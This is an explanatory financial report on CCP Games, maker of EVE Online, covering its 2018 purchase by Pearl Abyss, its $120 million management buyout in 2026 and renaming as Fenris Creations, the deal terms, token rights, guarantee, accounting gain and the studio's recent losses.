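# CCP Games' $120 million buyback from Pearl Abyss and its renaming as Fenris Creations

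## The two companies and the 2018 purchase

CCP Games is an Icelandic video game company whose main product is EVE Online, a science-fiction game that hundreds of thousands of people play together online. The South Korean game company Pearl Abyss bought CCP in 2018 for $225 million. In May 2026 Pearl Abyss sold it for $120 million to CCP's managers and a group of investors, a type of deal called a management buyout, and on 6 May the studio took the name Fenris Creations. Google acquired a minority stake at the same time, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, became a research partner.

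The studio appears to have lost almost half its value in under eight years. The size of the loss depends first on what Pearl Abyss paid in 2018, and published figures for that price differ by more than $200 million.

### CCP and EVE Online

Reynir Harðarson, Þórólfur Beck Kristjónsson and Ívar Kristjánsson founded CCP Games in Reykjavík in 1997. It was first called Loki Multimedia, according to The Nosy Gamer's blog post *CCP Games Rebrands To Fenris Creations* (2026). The later name CCP stood for Crowd Control Productions. Hilmar Veigar Pétursson, who led the 2026 buyout, has been chief executive since 2004. At the time of the sale to Pearl Abyss, the company had 250 employees in studios in Reykjavík, London and Shanghai. Fenris Creations (2026) announced at the buyout that all three studios would continue operating.

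EVE Online, released in May 2003, is a persistent online world that runs day and night on the company's servers and keeps changing while individual players are logged out. Most online games of this size run many copies of their world, each with its own population. EVE puts nearly all its players (China has a separate server) into one galaxy of several thousand star systems. Players largely run its economy. They mine ore, turn it into ships and weapons, and haul and trade the goods on markets where supply and demand among players set the prices. A pilot who loses a ship in battle has to build or buy another, so wars sustain demand for ore and new ships. Players also form corporations and alliances, which hold territory, make treaties and betray one another. In one battle, in the star system B-R5RB, thousands of players fought for 21 hours. The game has no final victory and no reset, which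 Fenris Creations (2026) stressed in an August press release: "mistakes stay made, debts stay owed". The Reykjavík Grapevine (2018) put the number of active monthly users at about 300,000, close to the population of Iceland.

Two more games set in the same universe were in development at the time of the buyout. EVE Vanguard is a first-person extraction shooter, in which players enter a dangerous area, collect what they can and must get out alive to keep it. EVE Frontier is an online space survival game that uses a blockchain, the kind of shared digital ledger that cryptocurrencies run on.

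CCP's record with games other than EVE Online was poor. Dust 514, a PlayStation 3 shooter set on the planets of EVE's galaxy, launched in 2013 and shut down in 2016. EVE: Valkyrie, a 2016 starfighter game for virtual-reality headsets, won praise, but too few people owned headsets for it to sell well. In 2014, CCP cancelled World of Darkness, an unreleased online game based on the properties of a tabletop publisher it had acquired in 2006.

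The virtual-reality venture led fairly directly to the sale of the company. CCP raised $30 million in 2015 from the American venture capital firm NEA and others, and spent heavily on games for the new headsets. The games brought in about $30 million in revenue, according to GamesBeat's *Eve Online maker CCP Games sells to Black Desert Online’s Pearl Abyss*. Pétursson called this a good outcome for a market that size, but not one that justified further investment on the same scale. In October 2017 CCP decided to close its Atlanta studio and sell the one in Newcastle, which affected about 100 employees. It turned back to games for PCs and phones and hired an investment bank, the Raine Group, to present the new strategy to possible investors and buyers. During those meetings Pétursson met the people behind Black Desert.

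### Pearl Abyss and its reasons for buying

Pearl Abyss, founded in 2010, then had one product, Black Desert Online, a fantasy MMORPG (massively multiplayer online role-playing game). The game launched in Korea in December 2014, according to the Korean broker Mirae Asset Securities. Outside publishers then took it to Japan and Russia in 2015 and to the United States and Europe in 2016. The game was very profitable. At a press conference in August 2017, the company put the game's development cost at 12 billion won and its total sales so far at about 340 billion won, according to Inven Global's *Kyung In Jung, CEO of Pearl Abyss* (2017).

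Pearl Abyss held that press conference ahead of its stock market listing, planned for the following month on KOSDAQ, the Korean exchange favoured by younger technology firms. It was offering 1.8 million shares at an expected 80,000 to 103,000 won each, which would raise between 144 and 185 billion won. Jung, the chief executive, said part of the money would go into new games and the rest into acquisitions, and that the company was interested in studios that could make games from their own material, as Pearl Abyss did. The purchase of CCP a year later fit that plan, but the first payment alone, 252.4 billion won, was more than the listing had been expected to raise. Between the listing and the purchase, Pearl Abyss launched a phone version of Black Desert in Korea in February 2018 and had its best half-year of sales to date.

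Pearl Abyss's main motive was to stop depending on one game. Jang points out in *Pearl Abyss Resolves 3-Year Wait for 'Black Desert' Continental Expansion* that all of the company's sales came from Black Desert before 2018. By 2020, EVE supplied 15.2% of them. Pearl Abyss also wanted CCP's experience of selling online games directly to players in Europe and North America, where it had relied on other publishers. Pearl Abyss (2018) emphasized this experience in the joint press release on the purchase, in which Jung praised CCP's 15 years of digital distribution and hoped to use its methods in running all the group's games. In 2026, Pearl Abyss gave much the same account in Inven Global's *Pearl Abyss Sells 'EVE Online' Developer CCP Games to Secure Financial Health*, saying it had wanted a globally known title and a more varied portfolio.

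CCP had about $40 million in the bank, and Pétursson told GamesBeat that "the best time to raise money is when you don't need it". He also noted that Asian stock markets valued game companies more highly, relative to their earnings, than Western ones did. In a 2019 GamesIndustry.biz interview, *CCP: China will be EVE Online's biggest market in two years*, Pétursson traced the decision back to Nexus: The Kingdom of the Winds, a Korean game of the 1990s that CCP's founding team had "studied to pieces" as the model for a single shared world.

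### The terms of the deal

The two companies announced the agreement on 6 September 2018, with completion due on 12 October. Pearl Abyss bought all of CCP's shares. CCP would continue to develop games as a separate studio under its existing management, and its publishing expertise would serve the whole group.

The lead seller was Novator, CCP's largest owner and the investment company of the Icelandic businessman Björgólfur Thor Björgólfsson. Two American venture capital firms, General Catalyst and NEA, were also sellers. Birgir Már Ragnarsson, who represented Novator at CCP, had joined the board in 2005 and was chairman at the time of the sale. He said in the press release that Novator and its partners were "proud to hand over" the company to Pearl Abyss. He returned as chairman in May 2026, by then a co-founder of another investment firm, Omega Ventures.

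The price had two parts:

- $225 million, which Pearl Abyss paid at the outset.
- An earn-out of up to $200 million: up to $100 million for 2019 and up to $100 million for 2020.

An earn-out is a part of a purchase price that the buyer owes only if the acquired company later reaches agreed results. It suits a buyer and seller who disagree about the company's future, because sellers who expect fast growth can hold out for a price that reflects it, and the buyer pays that price only if the growth comes. GamesBeat mentioned that an earn-out is also meant to give people in the acquired company a reason to stay. Northstack's *Unpacking the CCP sale*, an Icelandic newsletter's analysis from the week after the announcement, found the arrangement unsurprising. Pearl Abyss was buying a game that already earned money steadily, and probably hoped its connections in Asia would make the game grow.

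Once Pearl Abyss owned all of CCP, it had to include the studio in its consolidated accounts, which combine the finances of a parent company and its subsidiaries as if they were one company. A weak year at CCP therefore lowered the profit that Pearl Abyss reported to its shareholders.

### Why Pearl Abyss never paid the earn-out

CCP missed its targets for 2019 and 2020, so the sellers received nothing beyond the first $225 million. Northstack's *Price of CCP not to include $200 million earn out* gives the fullest explanation, citing a report by the Icelandic business newspaper Viðskiptablaðið. According to that report, the two sides made some payments conditional because nobody knew how EVE would do in China. The plan was to bring EVE Online and a phone game, EVE Echoes, to Chinese players. The Chinese permits came later than CCP expected, and the revenue did not arrive in time.

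CCP's own announcements confirm the delay. A month before the sale, the studio and the Chinese publisher NetEase set out a timetable in CCP Games' *NetEase Games and CCP Engage in Strategic Cooperation* (2018). EVE Online's previous Chinese operator would stop running the game on 30 September 2018, NetEase would open a beta test in October, and the phone game, then named Project Galaxy, would follow worldwide in 2019. In the spring of 2019, Pétursson still expected China to become EVE's largest market within about two years.

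But a foreign game needs a government permit before a publisher can operate it in China, and CCP Games (2020) did not announce that EVE Online had one until 12 March 2020, with the open beta still to come. By then the first earn-out year had ended. The permit also covered only the PC game, and The Nosy Gamer's *CCP Gets Permission From CCP To Reopen* (2020) noted that the phone version was still waiting for separate approval. EVE Echoes reached phones on 13 August 2020, with less than five months of the second year left (CCP Games, *EVE Echoes Launches on iOS and Android Today*, 2020). Pearl Abyss was having similar trouble with its own game, Black Desert Mobile. China had stopped licensing Korean titles in 2017 during a diplomatic dispute, and the game did not get its permit until 2021.

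The sellers might not have earned their $200 million even if the permits had arrived on time. Northstack describes the condition as enough revenue from operations but gives no threshold, so its report doesn't show how far short CCP fell. The size of the payments suggests a demanding target. By Jang's figures, CCP's sales rose from 56.3 to 73.6 billion won in 2020, but the higher figure is only about $65 million at the exchange rate of the 2018 deal. Each instalment of the earn-out was therefore larger than the studio's entire revenue in the year it covered. EVE Echoes would not have made up the difference at the pace of its later sales. InvestGame's *CCP Games* (2026) puts players' purchases in the app at $52.3 million over its nearly six-year life. An earlier start in China might have changed those numbers, but the target probably assumed a very large success there, and the late permits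 removed whatever chance there was of that.

### Why reports give three different prices

The maximum price was $425 million, which combined the first payment and the full earn-out. Most of the English-language trade press used this figure in headlines in September 2018. GamesIndustry.biz's *Eve Online studio CCP acquired by Pearl Abyss*, for example, said in its summary line that the buyer "spends $425 million", and explained further down that the sum included a bonus conditional on financial targets. The joint press release gave no price. Later articles repeated the figure without mentioning the condition, and GamesBeat still gave it as the purchase price when it reported the buyout in 2026.

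Northstack noted at the time that $425 million would be the highest price ever paid for an Icelandic technology company, just above the $415 million that the American drug maker Amgen paid for the genetics firm Decode in 2012. Without the earn-out, the price for CCP was far below what Amgen paid.

Pearl Abyss actually paid $225 million. Korean coverage included this figure from the first day, in Inven Global's *Pearl Abyss Acquires CCP Games, the Developer of EVE Online*. The same discrepancy appeared in Icelandic coverage. The Reykjavík Grapevine reported a price of 46 billion krónur in 2018, and its *CCP, Known For Eve Online, Buys Control From South Korean Parent Company* (2026) corrected this to 26 billion, because CCP had missed its benchmarks.

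MMOHuts' *Pearl Abyss sells CCP Games back to its management for $120 million* gives a third figure, $180 million to $200 million, also before any performance payments, but does not explain it. The most likely cause is the exchange rate. Jang gives the 2018 price as 252.4 billion won, which equals $225 million at about 1,120 won to the dollar. The won has weakened since then, and in its filing on the 2026 sale Pearl Abyss equated $120 million with 177.1 billion won, or about 1,480 to the dollar. Converting the 2018 price in won at a rate between those two, from roughly 1,260 to 1,400, gives $180 million to $200 million.

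If that is the cause, the low figure is the same $225 million converted into won at one rate and back into dollars at another, not a sign of a cheaper deal or an undisclosed refund. The exchange rate also affects any comparison with the 2026 sale, because Pearl Abyss keeps its books in won, and each dollar it received for CCP was worth about a third more in won than each dollar it had spent.

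## The terms of the 2026 sale and the size of the discount

Pearl Abyss sold CCP for $120 million (177.1 billion won) through Pearl Abyss Iceland ehf., a holding company it had set up in 2018 to buy the studio. The holding company owned all of CCP's shares. CCP's managers and their investors bought the studio through another Icelandic private limited company, Second Genesis ehf.

The board of Pearl Abyss Iceland approved the sale on 30 April 2026, and the deal closed on 6 May, according to Pearl Abyss's first-quarter shareholder letter (2026). The sale covered all 10,973,763 CCP shares. The Korean news site DigitalToday, reporting on the stock exchange filing, put the price at 15.4% of Pearl Abyss's consolidated total assets. The Nosy Gamer's *The Final Board Of Directors' View Of CCP Games* (2026) reports that the three Pearl Abyss representatives on CCP's five-person board resigned the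 day the deal closed.

A sale was probably well advanced before the board voted. Pearl Abyss's balance sheet for 31 March, at least a month before the vote, already listed CCP's assets and liabilities separately as "held for sale". International accounting rules allow this only if a sale was highly probable on that date, not if it became so later.

Pearl Abyss has disclosed little about how the two sides arrived at $120 million. It told Inven Global that it had set the price "objectively", considering CCP's business structure and market conditions, but did not mention a valuation method or a rival bidder. The buyers were the people who knew the studio's prospects best. Without a known competing offer, outsiders can't tell whether an open auction would have brought a higher price.

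### The $20 million in token rights

Pearl Abyss received $100 million of the price in cash and the other $20 million in token acquisition rights, which entitle it to crypto tokens. DigitalToday and InvestGame did not specify which tokens. BlockchainGamer.biz's *CCP Games goes independent with $120 million management buyout* identified them as tokens of EVE Frontier, the studio's blockchain game, while WN Hub's *Pearl Abyss has sold CCP back to its CEO* presented this only as a belief.

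The identification is very likely correct. CCP's owner had disclosed in its annual accounts that the studio was developing a blockchain network and planned to issue tokens on it once it was finished. EVE Frontier uses this technology, and the game's white paper describes the planned token, called EVE. Players will need EVE to buy advanced mining lenses, which let them extract Crude Matter, a raw material they can refine into fuel for advanced ships and stations. Demand for the token should therefore depend largely on how many people play the game and how much fuel they use.

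Version 0.7.5 of the white paper still described the token as something the developers would launch later, on a blockchain called Sui. Pearl Abyss can't spend a right to receive this token as it could spend cash, and until the token trades, there is no market price to check the $20 million against. The right could be worth nothing if EVE Frontier fails, or much more than $20 million if the game succeeds. Pearl Abyss gave up all its shares in the studio but kept an interest in one of the studio's riskiest projects.

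The arrangement also made the purchase easier to finance, because the buyers needed only $100 million at closing. The rest of the price will probably come from tokens that the studio creates itself at little immediate cost. Every token that goes to Pearl Abyss adds to the supply, so other holders will bear part of the cost later. The 2018 earn-out depended on financial targets, whereas the value of these rights will depend on what traders and players pay for a token.

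Pearl Abyss did not yet hold any EVE tokens of value at the end of June. Inven Global's *Pearl Abyss Provides $100M Guarantee for four Years Following CCP Sale* reports that the crypto assets left in the group's half-year accounts were worth only 1.4 billion won, about $0.9 million, and were almost all stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar. The rights to the EVE tokens probably appear elsewhere. The balance sheet that Pearl Abyss (2026) published with its second-quarter letter shows "other non-current assets" of 35.1 billion won, up from 0.5 billion in March. A $20 million right would account for about 31 billion won of that.

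CCP had already used the same kind of promise to pay for EVE Frontier's development. In 2023 the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $40 million funding round for the game. The investors, including the games fund Bitkraft, took their stake as an allocation of tokens, according to BlockchainGamer.biz. They did not become shareholders in CCP, so Pearl Abyss could still sell every share in the company three years later.

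The blogger Croda, who analyses the studio's finances every year, found in *Review of the 2025 Pearl Abyss Iceland Report & Accounts* (2026) that the Pearl Abyss Iceland group had received $10 million for "token warrants" in 2022 and $27.5 million in 2023. Together the payments come close to the announced $40 million. Because the group had not delivered any tokens, it recorded the payments as deferred revenue, a liability that stays on the balance sheet until the company supplies what it has sold. In 2025 it issued about $20 million more in warrants, in exchange for intangible assets instead of cash. With a smaller payment for an "exclusivity right", the total reached $60.4 million.

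The buyers evidently took over this obligation along with the shares. When Pearl Abyss separated CCP's figures from its own in the March balance sheet, its "other non-current liabilities" fell from 94.5 to 7.2 billion won. The drop of about 87 billion won is close to $60.4 million at the sale's exchange rate. Fenris therefore owes tokens to its earlier backers and, most likely, to its former owner.

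### The guarantee to the buyers

Pearl Abyss also guaranteed obligations to the buyer of up to $100 million. It did not disclose this risk when it announced the sale, but revealed it in its half-year report of 14 August. The guarantee lasts 48 months from closing, until May 2030.

Pearl Abyss's guarantee covers the seller's representations and warranties, which are promises about the state of the company being sold. A seller might promise, for example, that the company has no hidden tax debts or lawsuits, that it owns its intellectual property and that its accounts are accurate. If a promise proves false, the buyer can claim damages. Inven Global explains that the Korean parent had to step in because its subsidiary Pearl Abyss Iceland, which made the promises to Second Genesis, is being dissolved. The subsidiary's board decided this on 25 June, and once the liquidation is complete, the buyer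 will have no seller left to claim against. Since the guarantee runs from the day of closing, seven weeks before that decision, the two sides had probably allowed for the dissolution when they made the deal.

The $100 million limit on claims equals the cash part of the price. A Pearl Abyss footnote describes it as 100% of the sale price, which leaves out the token rights. At worst, Pearl Abyss would have to return as much cash as it received and would keep only the rights. It has not set aside any money for a claim, which suggests it considers one unlikely. It could also afford to pay, since at the end of June it had about 700 billion won in cash and short-term financial instruments, more than four times the maximum claim.

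The buyers are unlikely to bring a claim against Pearl Abyss because they are CCP's own managers. They ran the company throughout Pearl Abyss's ownership and knew its contracts, tax affairs and accounts at least as well as the seller did. Inven Global points out that they could hardly argue that they were unaware of its condition. For the same reason, sellers in management buyouts sometimes give weaker promises or none.

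That makes a guarantee for the full cash price somewhat surprising. The outside investors, who lacked the managers' knowledge of the company, may have wanted this protection before they committed their money. Managers also can't fully check some matters, such as whether the seller owns the shares free of other people's claims.

To claim under the guarantee, the buyer would have to prove that something Pearl Abyss Iceland had promised about the company was untrue. The guarantee does not cover loans to Fenris, and Pearl Abyss would owe nothing if the studio ran out of money because a new game failed.

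### How far the price fell

The fall since 2018 ranges from 31% to 72%, depending on the starting figure, the treatment of the token rights and the currency.

| Comparison | 2018 | 2026 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum price in 2018 with full price in 2026 | $425 million | $120 million | 72% |
| Price paid in 2018 with full price in 2026 | $225 million | $120 million | 47% |
| Price paid in 2018 with cash received in 2026 | $225 million | $100 million | 56% |
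| Same as the 47% comparison, in won | 255 billion | 177.1 billion | 31% |
| Same as the 47% comparison, in krónur | 26 billion | 15 billion | 42% |

The 72% figure overstates Pearl Abyss's loss because it includes the unpaid earn-out, but it does show how far the studio fell short of the best outcome the 2018 deal allowed for. The sale price was 47% below what Pearl Abyss actually paid if the token rights are worth their stated value, and 56% below if they turn out to be worthless.

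The much smaller fall in won comes from the exchange rate. A dollar was worth about 1,133 won in 2018, going by Inven Global's price of 255 billion won, and about 1,476 at the sale, or 1.3 times as many. The 2026 price was 53.3% of the 2018 price in dollars, and 53.3% multiplied by 1.3 is about 69%, which leaves a fall of 31%. (With Jang's 2018 price of 252.4 billion won, the fall is 30%.)

At the old exchange rate, $120 million would have been worth 136 billion won. The weaker won added the other 41 billion, which helped Pearl Abyss but had nothing to do with CCP's performance. If Pearl Abyss had kept its $225 million in a dollar account, it would have been worth about 332 billion won by the time of the sale, even without interest. The dollar comparison is therefore a better measure of how the studio's value changed.

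The figures in krónur come from The Reykjavík Grapevine and work out to about 116 krónur to the dollar in 2018 and 125 in 2026. Iceland's currency also weakened, but only by about 8%, so the price fell by nearly as much in krónur as in dollars. The 42% fall in krónur is approximate because the Grapevine's amounts are round numbers. None of these comparisons adjusts for inflation. A dollar bought less in 2026 than in 2018, so the price fell by more than 47% in real terms.

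The price also looks low relative to the studio's sales. Fenris Creations reported more than $70 million in revenue for 2025. The figure in CCP's own company accounts is $70.3 million, which means the buyers paid about 1.7 times annual revenue. But those accounts include sales to other companies in the same group. The consolidated accounts of Pearl Abyss Iceland exclude these sales and show revenue of $65.3 million, which gives a multiple of about 1.8. In 2018, Pearl Abyss paid roughly four and a half times CCP's sales in the following year.

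The price was lower even though the studio's revenue was higher in 2025 than in 2019. The buyers paid much less for each dollar of sales, probably in large part because the group around CCP had been reporting growing losses.

### The $50 million loan and the value of the whole business

A company's new owners inherit its debts and its cash, so analysts usually value the business by adding net debt (borrowings minus cash) to the price paid for the shares. If two studios had the same games and prospects but one owed $50 million, that studio's shares would sell for less.

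This matters for CCP because Pearl Abyss had lent that sum to the group. According to Croda, the loan originally came from a bank and passed to Pearl Abyss in 2023. It carried 4.6% interest and was due in October 2026. In 2025 the group apparently added the interest to the debt instead of paying it. Net debt rose from $37.4 million at the end of 2024 to $51.3 million at the end of 2025. When news of the buyout came out, BlockchainGamer.biz listed what would happen to the loan among its unanswered questions.

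The answer depends on which company owed the money, most likely Pearl Abyss Iceland, the holding company that stayed with the seller. A reader of Croda's blog noticed that the loan did not appear in CCP's own accounts. Figures from those accounts, quoted by The Nosy Gamer, support this. At the end of 2025, CCP had total assets of $61.2 million and shareholders' equity of $13.2 million, which leaves $48 million for all of its liabilities, less than the $50 million loan alone. One of CCP's subsidiaries could in theory have been the borrower, but a holding company that had bought CCP with its parent's backing is much more plausible.

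Pearl Abyss's balance sheet for 30 June also suggests that Fenris no longer owed the loan. If it had, Pearl Abyss would have had a claim of about 77 billion won, at that day's exchange rate, on an outside company. Its receivables totalled only about 74 billion won, and they must have included money that shops and online stores owed for its games. Its other non-current assets, at 35.1 billion won, were also too small to contain the loan. A debt between Pearl Abyss and its own holding company would not appear on the balance sheet, because consolidated accounts cancel out debts between members of a group.

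Croda expected the second-quarter results to reveal more, but Pearl Abyss listed no separate loan to Fenris in them. The holding company had just received $100 million in cash, enough to repay its parent before the liquidation. The buyers may instead have paid off the debt at closing, although nothing in the published terms suggests it. Either way, Fenris probably did not have to repay its former owner $50 million in October.

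Without the loan, which stayed with the seller, the studio's net debt at the end of 2025 was close to zero, and the sale valued the whole business at about $120 million. If the loan had gone with the studio, the value would have been about $171 million, or 2.6 times the group's revenue. Fenris kept a smaller debt, a $15 million advance that the studio received in 2025. It must repay the advance in quarterly instalments once EVE Frontier has its commercial release, with no fixed final date.

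Adjusting for cash also makes the fall since 2018 look smaller. CCP had about $40 million in the bank when Pearl Abyss bought it, so the $225 million price covered that cash and a business worth around $185 million. The fall from $185 million to $120 million is about 35%. This estimate is rough because any debts CCP had in 2018 would raise the starting figure, and its cash may have changed between December 2025 and the sale.

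Pearl Abyss's total loss depends partly on what the loan paid for. BlockchainGamer.biz understood it as financing for CCP's operations, which would add $50 million to the $225 million purchase price. But the bank lent the money to a company created for the acquisition, so the loan may well have paid for part of the purchase, in which case the $225 million already includes it. Pearl Abyss also put $3 million of new share capital into the holding company in 2022, according to Croda's earlier post, *Pearl Abyss 2022 Accounts* (2023). Its known payments therefore total between $229 million and $279 million. It received $100 million in cash and $20 million in token rights, leaving a shortfall of $109 million to $159 million.

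Croda calculates a larger loss, $188 million, by adding $82 million of losses since the purchase to the original price and subtracting the $120 million sale price. This figure is probably too high because it assumes that Pearl Abyss paid for all of those losses. CCP had its own cash to draw on, token investors supplied $37.5 million, and part of any reported loss is depreciation, which uses no cash in the year the company records it.

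### How Pearl Abyss could book a gain

Pearl Abyss recorded a gain of 30.4 billion won on the sale, even though it sold CCP for less than it had paid. Under accounting rules, a seller calculates its gain by comparing the sale price with the asset's carrying value, its value in the seller's accounts at the time, rather than with the original purchase price. The seller reports a gain if earlier losses and write-downs have brought the carrying value below the sale price.

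By the end of March 2026, CCP's carrying value on Pearl Abyss's books had fallen to 158.4 billion won, the difference between 336.7 billion won in assets held for sale and 178.2 billion won in related liabilities. This was 18.7 billion won less than the agreed sale price. At the exchange rate of the sale, it was about $107 million, less than half of what Pearl Abyss had paid for CCP.

Most of the assets were intangible, such as rights to games. They also included goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets. Pearl Abyss's intangible assets fell from 257 billion won in December to 11.4 billion won in March, when it reclassified CCP as held for sale.

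Pearl Abyss wrote down a large amount of goodwill in 2022, as a company must when a business it bought earns less than expected. Croda reports the write-down as $50 million in the accounts of Pearl Abyss Iceland but, in *Pearl Abyss 2022 Accounts*, as only about 37 billion won (roughly $29 million at that year's exchange rates) in those of the Korean parent. Asia Business Daily confirms that the parent was affected, reporting that Pearl Abyss attributed a net loss in its results for late 2022 partly to write-downs of intangible assets and partly to exchange rates.

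Ordinary losses reduced the carrying value further. The remaining value can be roughly estimated from the holding company's accounts. The purchase price was $226 million, and Pearl Abyss added $3 million in 2022. Subtracting the group's $82 million in net losses through the end of 2025 and the $50 million write-down leaves about $97 million, or 143 billion won at the exchange rate of the sale. Pearl Abyss's own figure was somewhat higher, at 158.4 billion won, which would make sense if it had written off less in 2022.

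The sale price exceeded CCP's March carrying value of $107 million by 18.7 billion won, which accounts for only part of the 30.4 billion won gain. In the second quarter, Pearl Abyss reported a profit of 28.7 billion won from discontinued operations, the line for businesses that a group has sold or is selling. Since that figure includes the gain, CCP must have lost about 1.7 billion won between the end of March and the closing on 6 May. That loss lowered the carrying value and raised the gain by the same amount. About 10 billion won of the gain remains unexplained.

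Currency differences are a plausible source for it. When a Korean group owns a foreign company, it has to convert that company's net assets into won for every balance sheet. If the won weakens, the converted value rises. The group records this increase in a reserve within its equity, not as profit. When it sells the company, it must move the accumulated amount into profit. The won lost so much value against the dollar over the eight years that such a reserve could easily have supplied 10 billion won.

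The published balance sheets do not confirm this. Accumulated other comprehensive income, which includes the reserve, was 50.3 billion won at the end of March and 50.4 billion at the end of June. If Pearl Abyss released a large amount at the sale, new currency gains of about the same size must have replaced it within the quarter. That could have happened, since the won weakened further, to 1,541.5 per dollar by the end of June. Pearl Abyss may also have kept part of the reserve because the holding company still belonged to the group, in which case another gain may follow when the liquidation is complete. Changes in the exchange rate between the board's decision and the closing would also have affected the price in won.

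The profit figures at the front of Pearl Abyss's second-quarter letter cover only the businesses it kept, so they exclude the gain on CCP. The Nosy Gamer's *Pearl Abyss Q1 2026 Earnings Letter* (2026) explains that companies separate out a business they have sold so that investors can compare the remaining ones with earlier periods. Continuing operations earned 70.9 billion won after tax in the second quarter. Including discontinued operations, the total was 99.5 billion won, almost a third of which was the gain on CCP. Pearl Abyss had already reported the corresponding losses over the years it owned the studio.

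## Whether the studio was losing money

The group of companies around CCP lost $28.8 million in 2025, and CCP was still spending more than it earned when its managers bought it. Yet on the day the sale closed, Fenris Creations announced that it "remains profitable", with over $70 million in revenue for 2025 and strong reserves. Pétursson told players the same in a post on the game's website, *A New Era* (2026). Less than a week earlier, Inven Global had reported "persistent operating losses" at CCP that hurt Pearl Abyss's finances. An operating loss is how much a business's running costs exceed its revenue, before interest, tax and one-off gains.

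The phrase about persistent losses is Inven Global's own reporting and appears outside the quotation marks. The Pearl Abyss quotations there and in DigitalToday are about growth strategies and changed priorities, and do not mention losses at CCP. Readers often attribute the phrase to Pearl Abyss. The blogger Wilhelm Arcturus opened *EVE Online Layoffs as CCP/Fenris Reverts to it Pre-Acquisition Problems* (2026) with it, labelled it a translated Pearl Abyss statement, and thought it reasonable to conclude that one of the two companies was lying.

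InvestGame reports that Pearl Abyss gave the burden on its consolidated accounts as one reason for selling CCP, and the company may have said this to reporters. A year before the sale, when Pearl Abyss announced an operating loss of 5.2 billion won for the first quarter of 2025, it attributed the loss to higher development costs for CCP's new games, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pearl Abyss Posts 5.2 Billion Won Operating Loss in Q1* (2025).

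### Profits and losses from 2018 to 2025

The fullest figures come from the consolidated accounts that Pearl Abyss Iceland, the holding company, filed in Iceland each year. They cover the holding company, CCP and CCP's subsidiaries abroad. The net results below are from Croda's review of the 2025 accounts.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Net profit or loss ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, after the purchase | not available | −0.7 |
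| 2019 | about 48 | +13.6 |
| 2020 | about 62 | −1.3 |
| 2021 | about 64 | −7.9 |
| 2022 | 56.1 | −19.0 |
| 2023 | 56.0 | −18.8 |
| 2024 | 60.2 | −19.4 |
| 2025 | 65.3 | −28.8 |

The 2022 loss excludes the write-down of about $50 million. The revenue figures for 2019 and 2020 are converted from Jang's amounts in won, and the 2021 figure combines game sales and licence fees. Revenue for the seven full years totals about $412 million, matching The Nosy Gamer's total in *Pearl Abyss Sells CCP Games To CCP's Management Group* (2026).

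The losses can fairly be called "persistent" only in the later years. The group made a good profit in 2019, although Inven Global's subheading dates the operating losses from the 2018 acquisition and The Nosy Gamer recalled a loss in every year. It made a total profit of about $4 million from the purchase to the end of 2021, then lost $86 million over the next four years.

Revenue fell in 2022, the year CCP raised its subscription price by about 30%. Croda's *Review of the 2023 CCP Report & Accounts* (2024) estimates that the number of paying accounts dropped by 30% over two years, so the increase brought in almost no extra revenue. Licence fees, which came mostly from NetEase in China, fell from $10 million in 2021 to $4.1 million in 2025. But players' spending in the games recovered from $48.7 million in 2023 to $60.8 million in 2025.

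The losses grew anyway because costs rose faster than revenue. Operating costs rose by nearly $20 million, from $72.5 million in 2022 (excluding the write-down) to $92.1 million in 2025, while revenue rose by $9 million. Each year Croda calculates how much revenue the group would have needed to make a profit at its existing costs. This was $78 million for 2023 and, in *Review of the 2024 Pearl Abyss Iceland Report & Accounts* (2025), about $83 million for 2024. Croda's figure of $240,000 per employee for 2025 implies about $92 million. Although sales grew in both 2024 and 2025, the group was further from breaking even in 2025 than in 2023.

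The exchange rate probably accounts for some of the extra cost. Croda assumes that about 72% of the revenue moves with the dollar, while roughly 90% of the costs are in other currencies, mainly krónur and pounds. When the dollar falls, as it did in 2025, the same Icelandic salary costs more dollars. The average salary rose by about 15% that year, to $107,000, while the average number of employees fell by 4% to 385. Croda suspects that the people who left earned less than average, but a weaker dollar would also have raised the average salary in dollars.

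### The last four months before the sale

Pearl Abyss's half-year report contains CCP's results from 1 January 2026 until the sale on 6 May. Inven Global gives revenue of 31.6 billion won and operating expenses of 48.4 billion. The calculation runs as follows:

- Operating result: 31.6 − 48.4 = a loss of 16.8 billion won, or about $11 million. CCP spent 153 won for every 100 it took in.
- With the gain on the sale: −16.8 + 30.4 = a profit of 13.6 billion won.
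- Reported profit from discontinued operations: 16.6 billion won. The remaining 3 billion probably comes from tax credits and financial items.

The profit on the last line came entirely from Pearl Abyss's sale of CCP. Without that gain, CCP lost 13.8 billion won in a little over four months, almost as much as the 14.4 billion won it lost in the whole first half of 2025.

Revenue in these four months was close to its 2025 pace. Over a full year, the same pace would bring in about 92 billion won, compared with 92.8 billion in 2025. The operating loss would reach about 49 billion won, compared with about 41 billion in 2025. CCP was therefore losing money slightly faster than in 2025 while Fenris prepared its announcement.

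### EVE Online's profit and the cost of new games

Even so, EVE Online was very likely profitable, because it costs little to run. The direct cost of the group's sales was about $7 million in 2025, which left a gross profit of $58.7 million. The remaining $92.1 million of the group's spending went on developing and marketing games and running the company.

The published accounts don't divide that sum between EVE Online and the newer games, but they allow a rough test. General and administrative costs were 34% of revenue, or about $22 million. Charging all of that to EVE Online would still leave about $36 million of gross profit. The other $70 million of spending went mainly to development and marketing, so EVE Online made money as long as it accounted for less than about half of that $70 million. Croda believes most of the group's costs go into new games rather than EVE Online.

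CCP's directors gave the same reason for the losses. Their statement on the 2024 accounts, which The Nosy Gamer reproduces in *The Board Of Directors' View Of Pearl Abyss Iceland's 2024 Consolidated Financial Reports* (2025), attributes them to "deliberate and increased investment" in EVE Frontier, EVE Vanguard and Carbon, the game engine that CCP is opening to outside developers. The 2025 statement is nearly identical, but it moves the start of the projects' key release phases from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Each year of delay adds a year of salaries before the games can earn much. Marketing costs also rose by 34% in 2025, when CCP ran a large public test of Vanguard and sold early access to Frontier.

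CCP released the mobile strategy game EVE Galaxy Conquest in October 2024. It contributed little revenue. InvestGame estimates that players spent $3.5 million on it in its first full year.

The way CCP records development costs makes its losses look larger in the years before a release. Suppose a studio spends $10 million a year for three years on a game that then sells for five years. It spends the same cash under either of two accounting methods. It can record the cost as an expense when it spends the money, which lowers its profit by $10 million in each of the three years. Or, if it meets certain accounting conditions, it can treat the $30 million as an asset and record $6 million a year as an expense once the game is on sale.

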